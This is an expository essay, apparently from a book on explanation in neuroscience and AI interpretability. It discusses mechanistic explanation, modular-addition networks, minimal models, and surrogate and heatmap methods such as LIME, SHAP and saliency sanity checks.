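On this view, the clock is a how-possibly model of the attention step. It is a correct way to add on a circle, but trained networks do not use it. The finding is less of a problem for the rest of Nanda and colleagues' account, because they measured the cosine and sine of the sum after the hidden units, and both algorithms have to produce something like these values by that point. How the network computes them is in doubt, particularly whether the multiplication happens in the attention step or in the hidden units.

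Not all other researchers have adopted this conclusion. Riemenschneider and Frank still describe the standard network as a clock, and add that different designs may lead to other algorithms. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) treats clocks and pizzas as distinguishable and reports no sign of the pizza in networks trained on addition modulo 31. It uses a metric from Zhong and colleagues for how little the right answer's score depends on the difference between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues had reported values of 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network, and the new networks all fell between 0.976 and 0.990. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that clocks never occur, but the paper making that claim used different networks and measurements, so neither paper refutes the other.

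*Grokking Can Be Steered* shows that an algorithm's formulas can fit data well even when a different algorithm produced the data. The clock algorithm's formulas account for 81% of the variance in artificial data generated by the pizza algorithm, so a researcher who saw only that figure might well conclude that the clock algorithm had generated the data.

Whether the clock and the pizza are one mechanism or two depends partly on how much detail the question requires. The same answer explains why networks using either one need several frequencies, but working out what would happen after a change to the attention step requires knowing which one the network uses.

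### Badly chosen parts

All of this work depended on describing the network in terms of waves. With a different choice of parts, the same evidence could have looked like noise, as happened in a case described in *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026). Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number had seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. The paper attributes this impression to analysing the networks with waves that suit addition but not multiplication. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 17 modulo 113. When the analysis used waves based on the exponents, it showed that the network relied on only a few frequencies, much as the addition network does.

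In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed that intervening on the wrong parts of a system can be very misleading. They took a chip that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 found in early home computers and games consoles, and studied a simulation of it with methods from neuroscience. In one experiment they disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 kept all three games from starting. Disabling some of the others kept only one game from starting.

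A neuroscientist who got such results from a brain might conclude that there was a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording regard this as grossly misleading. Each transistor helps carry out a simple function, such as adding two binary digits, and is not specific to any game. One game may happen to depend on that function at a moment when the others do not.

The transistors pass Craver's tests for real parts. They have stable properties, engineers can detect and manipulate them, and disabling them changes the behaviour being explained. But although the experiment covered every transistor, it did not show what operation any of them performs or how they are organised into adders and memory registers. An explanation of how the chip runs a game would have to start from those larger units.

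An engineer who silenced the hidden units of the addition network one at a time would probably have learned just as little, because dozens of units share each frequency and the others would mostly compensate for the silenced one. Nanda and colleagues got clear results by removing whole frequencies, which they could do only because they had already worked out that frequencies were the parts to remove.

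## Explanations that do not describe a mechanism

The network that adds modulo 113 relies on waves of five frequencies. Other networks trained on this kind of task usually rely on waves too, though often at other frequencies. Describing one network's mechanism doesn't explain why this pattern is common, and describing a thousand networks would only show that the pattern holds in those networks.

Kaplan and Craver think that every explanation in neuroscience describes a mechanism, and that models that don't describe a mechanism can only describe or predict phenomena. They say that noticing a similar pattern in other systems "does nothing to explain the phenomenon we wanted to explain" and only shows that more phenomena need explaining. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, replies that neuroscientists sometimes want to explain the recurring pattern itself.

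### One pattern of firing in many kinds of neuron

In 1948 Alan Hodgkin injected current into single crab nerve cells and sorted them by how they responded. Class I neurons begin firing at a very low rate and speed up smoothly as the current rises. Class II neurons need more current to start, and then fire at a rate that changes little. Class III neurons can't keep firing. Neuroscientists have since found class I behaviour in crustacean motor neurons, the rat hippocampus and most of the mammalian cortex, though these cells differ greatly in their molecules. There are over 100 kinds of potassium channel alone, and a single neuron typically has more than a dozen types of ion channel.

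Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell supplied the main part of an explanation in 1986. It starts from detailed neuron models such as Hodgkin and Huxley's. Some variables in these models change much faster than others, so a modeller can replace a fast variable with the value it quickly approaches. This leaves two variables, the voltage and a slower one that brings the voltage back down. In a graph of these two, the state of a resting class I neuron sits at a stable point, close to an unstable point that acts as a threshold. Adding current moves the two points together until they merge and vanish. The state then has no stable point to settle at, so it travels around a closed loop and produces one spike each time around.

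Ermentrout and Kopell proved that all models with this transition can be converted into the same equation:

θ′ = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)·r

Here θ is the neuron's position on the loop, θ′ is how fast that position changes, and r is the input, measured from the point where firing starts. At 180 degrees, where the neuron spikes, the speed is 2 whatever the input is. At 0 degrees the speed is 2r, so a neuron with a small positive input moves slowly through this part of the loop. A full circuit takes π/√r units of time, so the firing rate is √r/π. The rate is about 0.032 when r is 0.01 and 0.064 when r is 0.04. It falls smoothly to zero as r does, which is the defining feature of class I.

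Ross argues that this equation fails the 3M requirement. The variable r is a stimulus from outside the neuron, and θ is the state of the whole neuron, so neither corresponds to a part of the mechanism. The equation fails even on Kaplan's lenient reading, which requires only that at least one variable and one dependency correspond to something in the mechanism. Kaplan and Craver also hold that adding relevant mechanistic detail improves an explanation, but adding the channels of one neuron to this model would make it false of the others.

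Ross borrows the philosopher Robert Batterman's distinction between asking why something happens in a particular case and asking why it happens across many different cases. Batterman calls a model that helps answer the more general question a minimal model. Ross concedes that the equation by itself might only describe class I neurons. In her view, the equation explains their shared behaviour when combined with the proof that the detailed models all reduce to it.

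A mechanist could reply that the transition depends on how the currents in each cell balance, and that this balance is a feature of the cell's organisation. This is partly right, since only facts about a neuron's channels can explain why it has the transition. But the theorem is about what follows if a neuron has the transition, and it still does not describe a mechanism.

Networks B and C, which return the same output for every pair of numbers, are a small example of the difference. For any number z, relu(−z) = relu(z) − z. Substituting x1 − x2 for z turns B's formula, relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1), into C's, 2·relu(x1 − x2) + x2 − x1. The identity explains why two networks with different parts always give the same output, but it does not describe those parts. Someone who knew both mechanisms in full but had not noticed the identity could check any number of inputs and still think the matching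 outputs were a coincidence.

### Why a computation is worth performing

Chirimuuta objects to the mechanist view on different grounds, using computations that are useful as well as widespread. One is normalisation, in which a neuron's response is its own input divided by the total input to a group of neurons. In a simple version:

response = drive / (σ + sum of all drives)

The drive is the input a neuron would respond to if it were alone, and σ is a constant. Suppose σ is 10 and three neurons have drives of 10, 20 and 30. Their responses are 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. If the light doubles in strength and the drives double with it, the responses become 0.15, 0.31 and 0.46. The pattern across the neurons stays the same, and no neuron gets much closer to its maximum firing rate.

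Matteo Carandini and David Heeger call normalisation a canonical neural computation, a standard operation that brains apply in many places. Different circuits can carry it out, so Chirimuuta thinks that examining any one of them does little to explain why the operation is so common. She thinks it is common because it makes good use of neurons with a limited range, and she calls this an efficient coding explanation. In 2010 Shawn Olsen and colleagues simulated the smell system of the fruit fly and found that normalisation strengthened weak responses and made different neurons' responses less alike, so that they repeated less information. Their simulation represented each neuron by a single number, so the benefit did not depend on how a real circuit carries out normalisation.

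Her other case is the Gabor model of cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Each cell responds to stripes or edges of a certain width and angle in one part of the image. The model represents the cell's preferred pattern as a wave that fades out under a bell-shaped curve. A narrow bell locates the pattern precisely but covers too few stripes to measure their spacing well, and a wide bell does the opposite. Dennis Gabor showed in 1946 that the product of the two uncertainties can't fall below a fixed limit, and that waves of this shape reach it. John Daugman extended the result to images in 1985. If V1 cells have to encode both where a pattern is and how fine it is, no other shape would do it better.

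This model has explanatory power by Woodward's measure because people can use it to answer what-if questions. For example, if position mattered less to the animal, a wider bell would be better. Chirimuuta's *Explanation in Computational Neuroscience* (2018) compares some efficient coding explanations with non-causal explanations in physics and biology. An example from machine learning is that a single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive or. An engineer who tries to train one to do so will fail, however long she spends, because no straight line separates the inputs correctly. That fact explains her failure, although it is not an event or a part of the unit.

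Mechanists have two replies. *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation* argues that the variety of circuits behind a canonical computation does not show that neuroscience has a separate kind of explanation. The other reply is that a computation's usefulness explains nothing about a brain that does not perform it, so researchers also need evidence about the cells. This is true, but they need that evidence to establish that the explanation applies. It does not replace the part about usefulness, because a full account of the circuit behind one cell's response would still not explain why a different response would have been worse.

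In *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?*, Brun compares several accounts, including those of Chirimuuta and Ross, and concludes that many can meet the same criteria as causal explanations but some can't.

### Mapping one brain onto another

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, agree that neuroscience needs abstract models but think these models can still describe mechanisms. They add two requirements to 3M and call the result 3M++.

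The first is that the model must be runnable. It has to take the kind of input the real system takes, perform the task on new cases, and predict what the system does. This limits how much detail a modeller can omit. A diagram with one box for each visual area omits too much, because it can't categorise a photograph. Cao and Yamins prefer the least detailed description that still works, much as Levy does in defending abstraction.

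The second requirement concerns how to match the model's parts to the brain's. No two monkeys have the same neurons, so researchers can't match neurons one to one across monkeys, at least in the later visual areas. Instead, they predict each neuron's response in one monkey from a weighted sum of the responses of neurons in the same area of the other. Cao and Yamins propose that a model should map onto a brain in the same way as one brain maps onto another, so if weighted sums are good enough for comparing two monkeys, they are also good enough for comparing a network with a monkey.

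A weighted sum can't reproduce the non-linear steps between successive areas of the visual pathway. When recordings are compared using weighted sums, the same area in two animals is also much more alike than two areas in one animal. The requirement excludes a network with one enormous hidden layer, even if its outputs are right, because it has nothing to match the sequence of areas. It also excludes a seven-layer network that other researchers fitted to a detailed model of a single brain cell. That network predicts the cell's output very well, but its layers don't correspond to anything inside the cell.

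Deep networks trained to categorise images do better, with their last hidden layers predicting about 50% of the variance in the responses of the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area. Cao and Yamins use unpublished measurements to adjust for how imperfectly one monkey's responses predict another's, which raises the figure to about 87%. They conclude that such networks can be reasonably good mechanistic models. They also count the Gabor model as mechanistic, because the output of each of its filters corresponds to the firing rate of a V1 cell. They may be right about how the model relates to the cells, but Chirimuuta's point was about why the cells have filters of that shape.

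Whether 3M++ rescues the mechanist view depends on which differences between networks a comparison by weighted sums can leave out. Networks B and C provide a test. B has two hidden activations, relu(x1 − x2) and relu(x2 − x1). C has one, relu(x1 − x2), and its direct connections deliver the value x2 − x1. B's second activation is the sum of C's two values, and C's direct value is B's second activation minus its first. Each network's internal values are therefore weighted sums of the other's, for every input. Both networks are runnable and always give the same output. If 3M++ required only this, C would count as a mechanistic model of B. But C has no unit that does what B's second unit does, and silencing the relu(x1 − x2) unit in each network affects their outputs differently.

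Cao and Yamins could answer that if two monkeys differed in the way B and C do, no single model could match both any better. They make the same point about weighted sums in general. This is a good answer for someone who wants to explain how monkeys see, because an explanation of something the whole species does shouldn't depend on one animal's wiring. But an engineer who wants to know what will happen when she removes a unit from the bank's loan model would be poorly served by it. For her, 3M++ weakens the original requirement, because a good fit between recorded activations does not show that the parts have the same effects. Sexton and Love's experiment is a reason for caution, since even activity from early visual areas worked only in a late layer.

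### The function and the environment

Cao and Yamins expect some mechanisms to have no short description as a series of meaningful steps. Selection shaped these mechanisms to perform a task, and they may not divide neatly into such steps. We can still ask what the task is and why the system's behaviour suits it. David Marr assigned these questions to the computational level, above the algorithmic level (how the system works) and the implementational level (where in the hardware it does so). Zednik applies all three levels to machine learning.

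His diagram has two horizontal arrows. The lower arrow runs from the system's input state to its output state and stands for f, the function the system computes. The upper arrow runs from one feature of the environment to another and stands for f′, a regularity in the world. Dotted lines join the ends of the arrows to show that the system's states represent the features above them. We say what the system does by specifying f, and why it does this by identifying f′ and showing that f corresponds to it.

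Suppose an engineer uses network A to predict whether a hall light is on from the positions of two switches. Here f is exclusive or, and f′ is the fact that the house's wiring turns the light on when exactly one switch is up. Network B would have the same f and f′ and would differ only in how it computes f. Zednik adds this computation to the diagram as a series of intermediate states along the lower arrow, and draws the physical components that carry it out below them.

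In Zednik's loan example, the intermediate states might be categories that the network has learned, such as one that roughly matches "foolhardy" and combines several facts about an applicant. Zednik also gives cases in which questions about physical location matter, even though the same program can run on any computer. After a fatal crash, investigators may need to recover data from a self-driving car's damaged hardware, and a loan applicant may want to know in which country a bank processes her records.

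Why-questions matter most when f corresponds to the wrong regularity. Zednik retells a well-known story about a neural network that learned to tell photographs of enemy tanks from photographs of friendly ones. The friendly tanks had all been photographed on a sunny day and the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Zednik calls the story "probably apocryphal" and refers readers to Gwern Branwen's collection of its many versions. It is still a clear illustration:

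| Photograph | Correct answer | Answer from the weather |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly tank, sun | Friendly | Friendly |
| Enemy tank, cloud | Enemy | Enemy |
| Friendly tank, cloud | Friendly | Enemy |
| Enemy tank, sun | Enemy | Friendly |

The training photographs come only from the first two rows, where the two rules agree. Someone who knows that f follows the weather can explain the network's success on those photographs and predict its failure on the others, without knowing anything about its units.

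The story also shows that the question of why f suits its environment can have two answers, because Zednik allows the environment to be either the one where the system learned or the one where people use it. The tank network's f suits the photographs very well, since weather perfectly predicts allegiance in them, but it would be useless on a battlefield.

A mechanist may object that the correspondence between f and f′ itself needs an explanation. The hall light does not directly set network A's weights, so if f matches a regularity in the world, something else must have caused the match. In a trained network, that cause was training.

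### Explanation by training

Training sets a network's weights, but developers choose the architecture, data, learning algorithm and objective (the measure of error that training reduces). These choices can help to explain why the network has one input-output mapping rather than another. In the tank story, once the network can predict every label from the weather, learning to detect tanks would not reduce its training error any further.

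A small calculation shows how all of these choices can matter. In the earlier example, pupils' mathematics grades depend on two uncorrelated attributes, with effects of 2 points and 0.5 points per unit. One network multiplies each attribute by two weights in turn, so the attribute's learned effect is their product. Every weight starts at 0.1, so both effects start at 0.01. Training reduces the squared error in very small steps, with plenty of data. If s is an attribute's true effect and a is the effect the network has learned so far, then a grows at the rate 2a(s − a). A second network has one weight per attribute, starting at 0.01, and its effects grow at the rate s − a.

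| Training time | Two weights in a row: first effect | Two weights in a row: second effect | One weight: first effect | One weight: second effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1.87 | 0.07 | 1.73 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.49 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

If the engineer stops training at time 2, the network with two weights in a row has almost learned the first attribute but barely uses the second. The network with single weights has learned about 87% of each. A description of the finished two-weight network would show that it barely uses the second attribute. The training history explains why, and we can also use it to work out what would happen with longer training, a different architecture or data in which the second attribute mattered more.

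Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli worked out this kind of learning for linear networks in 2014. Daniel Kunin and colleagues extended the approach in *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) to some two-layer networks, including non-linear ones, that start from very small weights. In their account, most units stay nearly inactive at first. A few then grow quickly and the loss drops, while the rest stay nearly inactive until a later drop. The theory predicts the order, timing and size of these drops. For modular addition, it predicts that a network learns waves one frequency at a time, starting with the strongest frequency in the inputs' encoding of numbers.

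That prediction helps answer why so many networks use waves, but it can't explain why the network that Nanda and colleagues studied ended up with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Their network received each number as a separate symbol, and in that format every frequency is equally strong. The task doesn't favour any frequency either. Multiplying every number by 2, modulo 113, turns correct sums into correct sums. For example, 70 + 60 = 17 becomes 27 + 7 = 34. The same change turns a wave of frequency 14 into one of frequency 28, so both frequencies fit the complete addition table equally well. Similar multiplications connect all the other frequencies.

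Something else must determine which frequencies the network uses, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces this to the random starting weights. Frequencies compete within each hidden unit, and which one comes to dominate depends on how strong each was at the start and how well its waves were then aligned across the layers. The paper analyses a simpler network than the one Nanda and colleagues trained. In the latter, the random choice of training pairs could also have affected the outcome.

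Theories of this kind predict what training will usually produce, such as waves at a few frequencies or an early preference for strong associations. To explain a particular network, an engineer also needs a record of its starting weights and the order of its data. With that record she could reproduce the network exactly, but doing so would explain no more than the perfect copy of the loan model did. The theories also cover small networks and simplified tasks, so an engineer can't yet use them to calculate what a large language model will learn.

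Mechanists can easily accept explanations that cite training, because training is a process with parts and operations. An algorithm measures errors and changes weights. A history of training explains mechanistically how the network came to exist, but not how the finished network turns an input into an output.

### Different questions, one network

If mechanisms, minimal models, regularities in the environment and training histories can each explain something, there may be no single correct form of explanation, a view philosophers call explanatory pluralism. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, defends a version for machine learning using two accounts that mechanists also rely on, Woodward's of causes and Craver's of relevance. On this version, an explanation identifies something a person could change to change the outcome, so people who want to change different things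 need different explanations.

Someone who asks why a model gave an image a certain label may want to know which features of the image mattered, and so which changes would alter the label. They may instead want to know how labels were distributed in the training data, and so what would happen with different data. Yao distinguishes four types of explanation by what the asker wants to know. Diagnostic explanations expose a model's inner mechanisms, explication explanations make its output understandable, expectation explanations give stable generalisations about its behaviour, and role explanations justify its use in a social setting. Role explanations require a level of analysis that Marr did not include, because people decide whether to act on a model's output. Yao denies that any of the four types can subsume the others.

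Pluralists can still limit what counts as an explanation. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart sets conditions for understanding something in the world with the help of a deep network, and they don't depend on a particular theory of explanation. Scientists need an argument that leads to the phenomenon and contains no irrelevant information. The argument may cite a law, a cause or a mechanism, or it may unify many phenomena under one pattern. It has to be correct, at least in its central respects, and the scientists must accept it with good reason and be able to draw inferences from it. Beisbart thinks that people who only use a network to make predictions typically fail to meet these conditions, because they don't know whether the network contains an explanation.

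Much of the dispute between Ross and the mechanists disappears once they specify which phenomenon they want explained. Ross accepts that a mechanism can explain why a single neuron shows class I behaviour, and claims only that it doesn't explain why so many different neurons do. They still disagree about Kaplan and Craver's claim that "explanation" has no defensible sense other than the mechanistic one, and the theorem about class I neurons is good evidence against that claim. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, similarly argues that many disputes over deep networks as models of the brain are about what would count as progress in neuroscience, which nobody can settle without first naming a goal.

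Answers to different questions can still conflict, because they have to be true of the same network. Suppose one engineer says the tank network tracks allegiance, and another finds that it only adds up the brightness of the sky. The first answer is about f′ and the second is about the mechanism, but they can't both be right about a friendly tank under cloud. Similarly, if a theory of training implies that a network learned the strong association first, but an engineer finds that an early copy relied only on the weak one, the theory is wrong about that network.

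## What surrogate models, heatmaps and probes show

Nanda and colleagues needed a detailed analysis to find out how a one-layer network adds two numbers. An engineer who has to answer a rejected loan applicant this week can't analyze the bank's model in that detail, so she will probably use a quicker method. She can fit a simpler model to the bank model's outputs, score how much each input contributed to one output, or search the model's activations for a particular property. Zednik distinguishes questions about what a system does, why, how and where, and thinks these techniques don't all answer the same one.

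### Fitting a simple model near one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a surrogate method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that it needs only a model's outputs, so it works on any model. If a network labels a photograph as a Labrador, the method runs as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar pixels.
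2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the network on every copy and record the probability it gives to "Labrador".
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger if the copy is closer to the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum to these probabilities, with one number for each patch.

The user then sees the patches with the largest positive numbers. For a text, words take the place of patches.

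More formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model and π stands for the weights from step 4. L measures infidelity by summing the squared differences between the outputs of f and g, each multiplied by the weight of the copy. Ω measures the complexity of g, such as the number of patches it uses. A surrogate with more patches usually fits better but is harder to read. In most of their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues allowed at most ten words or patches and looked for the best fit within that limit.

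We can apply the same idea to network B, which returns the distance between its inputs, by slightly changing those inputs. Near (3, 1) the surrogate is x1 − x2, which is exactly right whenever x1 is larger, but at (1, 3) it gives −2, while B returns 2. Near (1, 1) no weighted sum fits well, because B's output rises whenever the inputs move apart, in either direction. The best surrogate there is a constant, which gives both inputs an effect of 0. LIME can report how well the surrogate matches B on the altered copies, so the user could at least see that the fit is poor.

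A surrogate like x1 − x2 describes mathematically how the outputs vary near one input, and people can use it to predict the outputs for similar inputs. It does not describe the mechanism, because network C has different parts but would receive the same surrogate.

A surrogate may still identify the inputs that a model relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on models whose relevant inputs they knew. They trained decision trees and logistic regression models to classify reviews of books and DVDs, and limited each model to ten words per review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that LIME can identify the relevant inputs of simple models, but nobody has a list of a large network's relevant inputs to check its results against.

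"Why Should I Trust You?" also tested whether LIME helps people notice a bad model. The researchers deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to label snowy pictures as wolves. They showed 27 people ten of its predictions, two of which were wrong. At first, 10 people trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's results, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The participants learned what the classifier responded to without learning how it detected snow.

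Because the altered copies are random, two runs of LIME can give different results. Ribeiro and colleagues thought that weighting the copies by closeness made the method fairly robust to this randomness, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists the sampling among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

### Wrong somewhere or redundant

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to using surrogates for decisions such as bail and parole. If a surrogate agrees with the original model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who doesn't know which cases are wrong can't trust it for any particular decision. If it agreed every time, the original would be unnecessary.

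The second half of this dilemma applies only to surrogates that cover every input. The formula x1 − x2 matches B exactly near (3, 1), but it can't replace B. Even a surrogate that agreed with the model on every input would leave the model's mechanism unknown, as the agreement between B and C does.

Rudin is more concerned that a surrogate can match the original closely while using different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race even with age and criminal history included, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. If COMPAS scores fell steeply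 with age among young people and then levelled off, for example, a straight line would miss part of this pattern. If the racial groups also differed in age, the linear model could use race to reduce the resulting error.

She would therefore call surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. She would also prefer courts to use a model people can read. She says a list of three rules using only age and the number of past crimes is as accurate as COMPAS.

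Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that surrogates work differently from the original model and sometimes give different outputs. He argues that they can still provide understanding, because many good scientific models have the same faults. The ideal gas law, for example, assumes that gas molecules never interact. They do, but the law is simple and roughly accurate under known conditions, and it helps students understand how gases behave. Philosophers call deliberate falsehoods of this kind idealisations.

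Fleisher finds three benefits of idealisation in LIME. Its weighted sum is simple enough to work out by hand. Greying out a patch signals that the patch makes no important difference, much as the gas law signals this about interactions between molecules by setting them to zero. And because LIME considers only small changes, it directs attention to changes people can probably make. A rejected applicant may be able to raise her income slightly, so it helps her to know whether that would be enough.

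This shows that a surrogate can be false and still help someone understand a model, but not that any particular surrogate does. Physicists know when the gas law fails and can compare it with the more accurate van der Waals equation. Someone who has run LIME on a network usually knows only how well the surrogate fits the altered copies of the input used to build it. Fleisher answers that scientists often have access to a phenomenon only through their models, and judge those models by their predictions and other virtues. He would apply the same standards to surrogates, but concedes that many may not meet them yet, because different methods often disagree about which inputs mattered most.

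Boge and Mosig (2025) argue in *Put it to the Test* that the results of XAI methods, or the explanations people base on them, must be testable. They draw a comparison with scurvy. The British navy gave its sailors daily lemons from 1797, but for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed and nobody knew why. Once scientists had identified vitamin C, they could explain that boiling the juice or storing it in copper tubes had made it much less effective. A surrogate model can also work well until conditions change. If it attributes a rejection to low income, an engineer can test this by raising the income in inputs not used to fit the surrogate and checking whether the original model responds as predicted.

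### Simplified networks on unfamiliar data

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues ran a test of this kind on small transformers. They simplified one component inside each network and left the rest unchanged, so their simplified models were much closer to the originals than LIME's are.

The first task was to complete sequences of nested brackets, such as ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. To close a bracket correctly, a network has to find the most recent one that is still open. The network's second attention step did this by comparing a list of numbers from the current position with lists from earlier positions. Friedman and colleagues compressed these lists to a few dimensions by keeping only the directions in which they varied most on a sample of the training data.

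With only four dimensions, the simplified network matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on patterns of opening and closing brackets seen in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. The compressed lists apparently kept coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer ones that the original needed for new patterns.

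A second simplification forced the attention step to use only the highest-scoring earlier position instead of a mixture of several. It matched the original network on new patterns but did slightly better than the original when brackets were nested more deeply than in training, so a researcher who relied on it would have made the opposite mistake and overestimated the network.

Friedman and colleagues then trained larger networks to predict the next character in Java programs. Here too, simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on unfamiliar languages (JavaScript, PHP and Go) than on Java. This gap was largest for names that had already appeared in the program. Simplifying a single attention head, one of several that work side by side in an attention step, reduced agreement on these names to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the other languages. Deeper nesting in the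 Java programs made no clear difference.

The researchers studied small networks and simplified only one component at a time. They suspected that simplifying several at once might make the gaps larger. Their results also suggest caution with LIME, whose fidelity score measures agreement with the model only on the altered copies near one input. A high score is weak evidence of agreement on inputs unlike those copies, where an engineer may most want to predict the model's behavior.

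### Dividing an output among the inputs

Heatmaps give each input element a score, and usually display the scores as colours over an image. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one pixel changes slightly. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides the output among the input elements. Starting from the output, each unit divides its share among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed to its sum, until the shares reach the input. In the basic version, the input shares add up to the original output as long as the units have no biases.

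For the input (3, 1), network B returns 2, all from the first unit. That unit's sum is 3 − 1, so x1 receives 3 and x2 receives −1. In network C, the single relu unit contributes 4 to the output, which divides into 6 for x1 and −2 for x2. The direct connections add −3 for x1 and 1 for x2, so the totals are again 3 and −1.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, cite a proof by Marco Ancona that for relu networks without biases, one version of relevance propagation is equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient. B and C compute the same function, so they have the same gradients and get the same scores. Although the method passes through every layer of a network, its result in cases like this depends only on the input-output mapping. Other rules for dividing the shares may give the two networks different scores.

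Another family of heatmaps uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Suppose that the bank's loan model knows only an applicant's income and place of birth. When a fact is missing, the engineer fills it in with values from other applicants and averages the scores:

| Facts supplied | Average risk score |
|---|---|
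| Neither | 0.300 |
| Income only | 0.500 |
| Place of birth only | 0.450 |
| Both | 0.794 |

Income raises the score by 0.200 if the engineer supplies it first and by 0.344 if she supplies it second. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.272. Place of birth adds 0.150 when it comes first and 0.294 when it comes second, so its value is 0.222. The two values add up to the whole difference between 0.300 and 0.794. With 20 facts there would be more than a million combinations to evaluate, so Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's SHAP method approximates the Shapley values.

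Shapley values can disagree with relevance propagation about the same output. For network B at (3, 1), with missing inputs set to 0, adding x1 first raises the output by 3, and adding it second raises the output from 1 to 2, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. Adding x2 first raises the output by 1, but adding it second lowers the output from 3 to 2, so its value is 0. Relevance propagation gave 3 for x1 and −1 for x2. Both pairs are calculated correctly and add up to 2. The −1 reflects that a small increase in x2 would lower the output, while the 0 averages two cases in which x2 has opposite effects.

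Each of these scores describes one way an output depends on its inputs, but not what the network does with those inputs. Rudin illustrates this with a photograph of a dog and two nearly identical heatmaps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". A person who saw only the first would probably think it explained the label.

### Randomising the weights

A heatmap that describes a network should change when the network changes. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps do this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. After each step they recomputed the heatmap and compared it with the original.

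They ran the test with several kinds of heatmap, on networks trained to recognise photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing:

| Method | How it works | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures the effect of small changes to each pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at the last convolutional layer | Map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Sets negative gradients to 0 while working back through relu units | Map stays almost the same |
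| Guided GradCAM | Combines the previous two methods | Map stays almost the same |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients on the way from a blank input to the real one | Looks similar, but the signs change |

Inspecting heatmaps by eye can be unreliable, as tests of integrated gradients and the method that multiplies each input by its gradient showed. The outline of a bird was still visible in the heatmaps after the researchers had randomised many of the network's layers. But the scores had lost their original pattern of positive and negative values, and the correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers changed.

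In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten 0, as it might for a network trained on the correct labels. They give the example of a heatmap for medical scans that stays the same after someone reassigns the diagnoses at random. Such a heatmap could not explain how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

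They pointed out that some of these maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks outlines in an image without training or access to the network. If a map describes a random network as well as it describes the trained one, it describes at most the image.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the test's result depends on the data, which makes it harder to interpret. The follow-up used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and compared networks trained on different labels with a random network. Guided backpropagation passed in this setup, as did the plain gradient, so the test gave no reason to prefer either. When a method fails the original test, the task may be part of the cause, for example if any map would highlight the object in the picture.

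Passing the test is also weak evidence that a map shows which regions mattered. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random pattern would pass, because its maps would change whenever the weights did, but those maps would reveal nothing about which regions mattered. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to maps from a new image classifier and went too far in concluding, because the maps changed with the weights, that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

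### The limits of adding up

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim proved a limit on any heatmap method that is complete and linear, as Shapley values and integrated gradients are. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and linear means that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. For neural networks and other sufficiently flexible models, such a method can do no better than random guessing at some simple tasks, including telling whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output.

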